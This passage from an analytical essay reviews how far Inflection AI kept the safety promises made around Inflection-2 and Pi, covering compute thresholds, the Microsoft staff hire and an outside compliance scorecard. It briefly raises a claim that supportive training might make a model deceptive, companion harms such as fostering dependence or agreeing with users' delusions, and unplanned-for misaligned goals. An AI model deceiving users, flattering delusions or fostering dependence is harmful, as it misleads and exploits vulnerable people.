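The first reply is fairly strong against the claim about deception. Inflection-2 learned from a general body of text, as its rivals did, and Gray gave no evidence that training it to be supportive would make it more deceptive. But his complaint about the policy holds up without that claim. A companion can do harm in ordinary ways, for example by encouraging a lonely person to depend on it or by agreeing with someone's delusions. Inflection consulted mental health professionals and promised research, but it released the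 product to the public before releasing that research, and none of the launch standards it named concerned dependence or manipulation.

A contributor to *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticized Inflection for treating safety "in a prosaic manner". The contributor thought it was much worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind at planning for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The October policy fits that description. It covers harmful content, malicious users and stolen models at length, but does not discuss a model with unwanted goals of its own.

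### Government testing and the compute thresholds

Inflection joined the testing arrangement agreed at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, lists it among the companies that supported working with governments to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. A week later, ministers said in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that under the agreement the companies would support independent evaluation and testing of "the next iteration of their models".

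Inflection-2 was the next iteration of Inflection's models, and it finished training within about two weeks of the summit. The post does not mention any completed or planned independent testing. This did not breach the summit agreement, because the model was still unreleased and the agreement was loose. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding and said it was unclear which models governments would test, or when. The UK's new AI Safety Institute was still building its evaluation process. The chair's statement also made each government responsible for models developed in its own country, so the United States was responsible for Inflection's.

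Two legal thresholds based on training compute also date from around this time, but neither imposed duties on Inflection when it made the announcement. President Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on the same day that Inflection issued its safety policy. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including red-teaming results. Inflection-2 used about a tenth of that. The planned successor might have come close to the threshold if "ten times larger" referred to compute.

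The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to evaluate it, test it adversarially and report serious incidents. Inflection gave its total only as "~10²⁵", so Inflection-2 could have been above or below the threshold. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

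## What became of the safety promises?

There is no public evidence that Inflection AI fully kept any of the four specific promises in its October 2023 safety policy. Inflection-2 probably never powered Pi. Microsoft hired most of the company's staff less than four months after the Inflection-2 announcement, which explains much of this, but two of the promises were already due by then.

### From Inflection-1 to Inflection-2.5

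In November 2023, Inflection AI wrote that Inflection-2 would "soon be powering Pi". Fifteen weeks later, on 7 March 2024, it announced Inflection-2.5 instead. In that post, Inflection AI described Inflection-2 only as a foundation model it had announced in November, and compared the new model's results with those of Inflection-1. That comparison would make sense if Pi's users were moving straight from Inflection-1 to Inflection-2.5. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI rolls out new large language model to its Pi chatbot* (2024) also says that Pi launched on Inflection-1 and switched to Inflection-2.5.

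There is no known report of Inflection-2 ever being used in Pi, though Inflection could have tried it on some users without telling them. Inflection-2.5 may have been Inflection-2 with more training, as its name suggests. If so, the promised alignment steps went into the later model. The company did not explain how the two models were related.

Pi began switching to Inflection-2.5 before Inflection announced the model. According to Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024), Pi had been using the new model "in recent weeks" and it now served most users. Inflection wrote in its post that the model was available to all Pi users.

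The only safety information in the post was a closing remark that the model kept Pi's "extraordinary safety standards". Inflection reported no red-teaming results and described its alignment training only as "unique empathetic fine-tuning". The July 2023 text of the White House commitments probably did not require more, because by Inflection's own figures the model was slightly weaker than GPT-4, but the company's own policy had no exemption for weaker models.

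More safety information would have been useful because Pi was now doing more. Suleyman had argued in May 2023 that Pi was safer because of its limits, which ruled out writing code. By March 2024, Inflection was advertising that people used Pi for coding and drafting business plans. Pi could also search the web, an ability that none of the published benchmarks tested.

Inflection also reported that the average conversation lasted 33 minutes and that one in ten lasted over an hour. It presented these figures as a success, and many users may have benefited from such long conversations. But a researcher studying whether people come to depend on an AI companion would also want to examine them, and Inflection had promised research on the risks of personal AI.

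An Axios reporter asked Pi whether it wished for any capabilities, and Pi answered that it sometimes wished it could truly experience emotions. Suleyman said this went too far and that Pi should have replied that it had no desires or motivations. "We should rein that in," he said. One answer is weak evidence about a model, but the question was simple, and Inflection was supposed to specialize in how Pi talked to users.

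### The four promises

Inflection's oldest safety promise was to publish a technical safety paper, which seems never to have appeared. Wang and colleagues reviewed Inflection's public documents up to the end of 2024 and found no report of safety evaluations, societal risks or adversarial testing. Such a paper would presumably have covered at least one of these.

If Inflection-2 never reached the public, Inflection-2.5 was the first model that should have come with safety documentation. Inflection published a good deal of material with it, all about capabilities, including a corrected version of a popular chatbot test and a processed set of physics exams for other developers to use. Wang and colleagues credited the company with disclosing known limitations, but they cite the October 2023 policy, which predates the model. For a later model, which they call Pi 3.0, they found sample prompts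 and responses that showed what it could do.

The public bug bounty had the clearest deadline, the end of 2023, and there is no sign that Inflection met it. Wang and colleagues gave the company a point for the closed pilot alone, again based on the October policy.

It is harder to establish what became of the companion research, due around the start of 2024. Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit for safety research because they found only that it belonged to a safety working group at MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, with no evidence of its own contributions. However, they were looking for AI safety research and might not have counted a psychological study of Pi's users, so their result is weaker evidence about the companion research than about the safety paper.

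Inflection published nothing that would let an outsider check whether it ran the evaluations and outside red-teaming that its policy required before launching Inflection-2.5, though it may well have done so.

### Microsoft hires the staff

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after Inflection announced the new model, Microsoft said it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) put Microsoft's payment to Inflection at about $650 million in cash, citing a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* divided this into $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and around $30 million for waiving any legal rights related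 to the hiring.

Inflection used the licence fee to pay back investors. Reuters' source said that Greylock, Dragoneer and some others would receive 1.5 times what they had put in. Microsoft also enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend it engineers for a transition period, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

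Pi stayed at Inflection, although most of the people who had made the safety promises were now at Microsoft. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users, since it had already built its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's licence to Inflection's technology was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept the technology and could sell it to others.

The CMA investigated whether this was a merger. Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals, who had each chosen to resign, and that the licence was meant to let them use what they knew without being sued. On 4 September 2024 the CMA decided against Microsoft on this point. It reasoned that AI technology quickly goes out of date without people to develop it, so a team with shared know-how can count as a business even without other assets. It also found that the team had continued Inflection's consumer work at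 Microsoft.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Pi accounted for between 0% and 5% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, and the CMA found that Inflection had not been able to "materially increase or sustain" its user numbers, although Suleyman had told Axios shortly before the deal that they were growing by about 10% a week. The case was about competition, so the clearance has no bearing on whether anyone should have taken over the safety promises.

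### Who was left to keep them

Hoffman stayed on the board, and Sean White, previously chief research and development officer at Mozilla, became chief executive. On the day of the announcement, the company would not disclose how many of its 70 employees would remain, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). The CMA removed the numbers from its published decision but called those who left "almost all" of the team. The number of safety team members who stayed is not publicly known. Inflection needed help from its former staff to keep things running, which suggests few experienced people remained.

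Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), the company's post about the change, promised that its privacy and data policies would stay the same and that Pi would not change immediately. It did not mention the safety paper, the bug bounty or any other safety undertaking. White presented a new management team in May, and said in *Redefining the Future of AI* that many more people would join in the coming days and weeks and that Inflection was still a public benefit company. Its stated purpose therefore did not change with its staff.

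Inflection's business changed more than its purpose. The company now planned to adapt its models for other companies and let outside developers build on them through an API, starting with Inflection-2.5 on Microsoft's cloud service. The October policy had relied on Inflection's monitoring of Pi. Such monitoring is harder when another company runs the product and deals with its users, and Inflection did not explain how it would adapt its safeguards.

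Pi also became a lower priority. In August 2024 Inflection announced that it would cap free users' messages, to reduce the load on its chips while it built up its business service, and would let users export their conversations. A year after the Microsoft deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described White's company as focused on practical business uses and less on "chasing superintelligence". This shift probably made the earlier plan to train ever larger models without stated safety thresholds less worrying, because Inflection had stopped racing to build them.

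### The White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough outside check on the promises in August 2025. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using only what each company had itself made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

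Inflection met 11 of the 30 indicators, or 36.7%, while the mean was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Among the seven companies that signed in July 2023, Inflection came last, 30 percentage points behind the next lowest, Amazon and Meta.

| Commitment | Inflection's points | Inflection | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
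| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 25% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Labelling AI-generated media | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | 43% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |

Even 11 points overstates Inflection's performance, because it got four of them by default. Those four were for labelling AI-generated media, and its main models produced no audio or images. Without those indicators, it met 7 of 26, or 27%. Anthropic also got the four points by default, but excluding them lowers its score only from 80% to 77%. Of Inflection's other seven points, those for reporting capabilities and for belonging to a forum on AI safety went to all 16 companies, and the one for listing prohibited uses went to every company except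 Apple.

The remaining four points set Inflection apart from at least some of the other companies. It earned them for its closed bug bounty, its disclosure of limitations, its work with the child-protection group Thorn, and its safety team. The last seems the most impressive, because among companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic, only Inflection and Google received credit for empowering their safety teams. But that point was based on the October 2023 policy. By the cut-off date most of the staff had been gone for nine months, so it may well have been awarded for a team that no longer existed in that form.

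The zero on red-teaming is somewhat harsh. Inflection had described its use of outside experts in the October policy, but Wang and colleagues gave no points because the company provided too little detail on how the testing worked and did not show that it covered all the risks named in the commitments. A more generous scorer could reasonably have given one point for using outside experts, which would have raised the total to 40%. Inflection also got zero on model weights, as did ten other companies. It had described restrictions on access to data and code but not to the weights specifically.

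The method has larger limits too. It gave companies no credit for anything they did in private, although only the commitment on public reporting actually required publication. Wang and colleagues accept that a company might have kept its other commitments without showing it, and that secrecy about security can be sensible. Inflection's zeros for red-teaming and weight security therefore mean that it did not demonstrate either, though it may have done both. The scores also do not account for the narrow scope of the July text, which arguably excused Inflection from several of these commitments.

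The result for public reporting is firmer because the promise was to publish, so not publishing breaks it. Inflection missed four of the seven indicators, with nothing found on appropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks or the results of adversarial testing. Three of those four concern safety results, which were also missing from the November 2023 post.

### Other outside checks

Inflection was already unusually secretive before it lost its staff. In October 2023 the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored ten leading models on 100 indicators of what their developers disclosed about how the models were built, what they could do and how they were used. Inflection-1 got 21 out of 100, ahead of only Amazon's Titan Text.

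In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments what they had done to meet them in the first year. Wang and colleagues note that only Inflection did not reply. It was by then a small company in upheaval after the Microsoft deal and might have missed the questions, so the lack of a reply alone is weak evidence.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more telling. Inflection was one of 16 companies that signed them, two months after most of its staff had left and with White already in charge. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Inflection's 2023 policy had lacked almost exactly this. In December 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI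 models, listed the companies that had published such frameworks, and Inflection was not among them.

Inflection had already announced its change of direction when it signed the commitment, which weakens that change as an excuse for missing it. The company could still fairly argue that the lapse created little risk, because the framework was meant for the most dangerous models and Inflection was no longer trying to build them.

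### Pi in late 2026

The best independent evidence about Pi's safety is more favourable, and it concerns a later version than the one Inflection described in 2023. Researchers at Northeastern University tested how several chatbots handled suicide and self-harm. *AI Safety*, a post by Inflection AI, quotes their finding that, of the models they evaluated, only Pi gave nothing except contacts and resources for getting help in both test cases. Inflection added that it did not think it had solved the problem.

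This is a good result on a danger that matters greatly for a companion, and the testers did not work for Inflection. But it rests on only two test cases, which do not cover slower harms such as dependence.

In late 2026 Inflection is still a private company in Palo Alto under White, offering Pi to the public and selling models to businesses. An undated job advertisement, Inflection AI's *Product Lead, Safety Systems & Trust*, still describes Pi as a "kind and supportive companion", much as the company did at the launch. Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* refers to a safety team that continuously monitors the company's policies and tools. It does not give the team's size or mention the power to stop a launch, which the earlier safety team had in 2023.

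Inflection AI is now more specific about self-harm than it was in the 2023 announcement. Its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* says that Pi interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm, tells users they are talking to an AI, and is only for adults. The protocol also explains part of the company's method, which is to show Pi examples of good responses to a crisis and to use "context engineering", which means choosing the instructions and other text that a model receives along with the user's message. Inflection also runs its own safety benchmarks on its models, but the protocol describes only their purpose and gives no scores.
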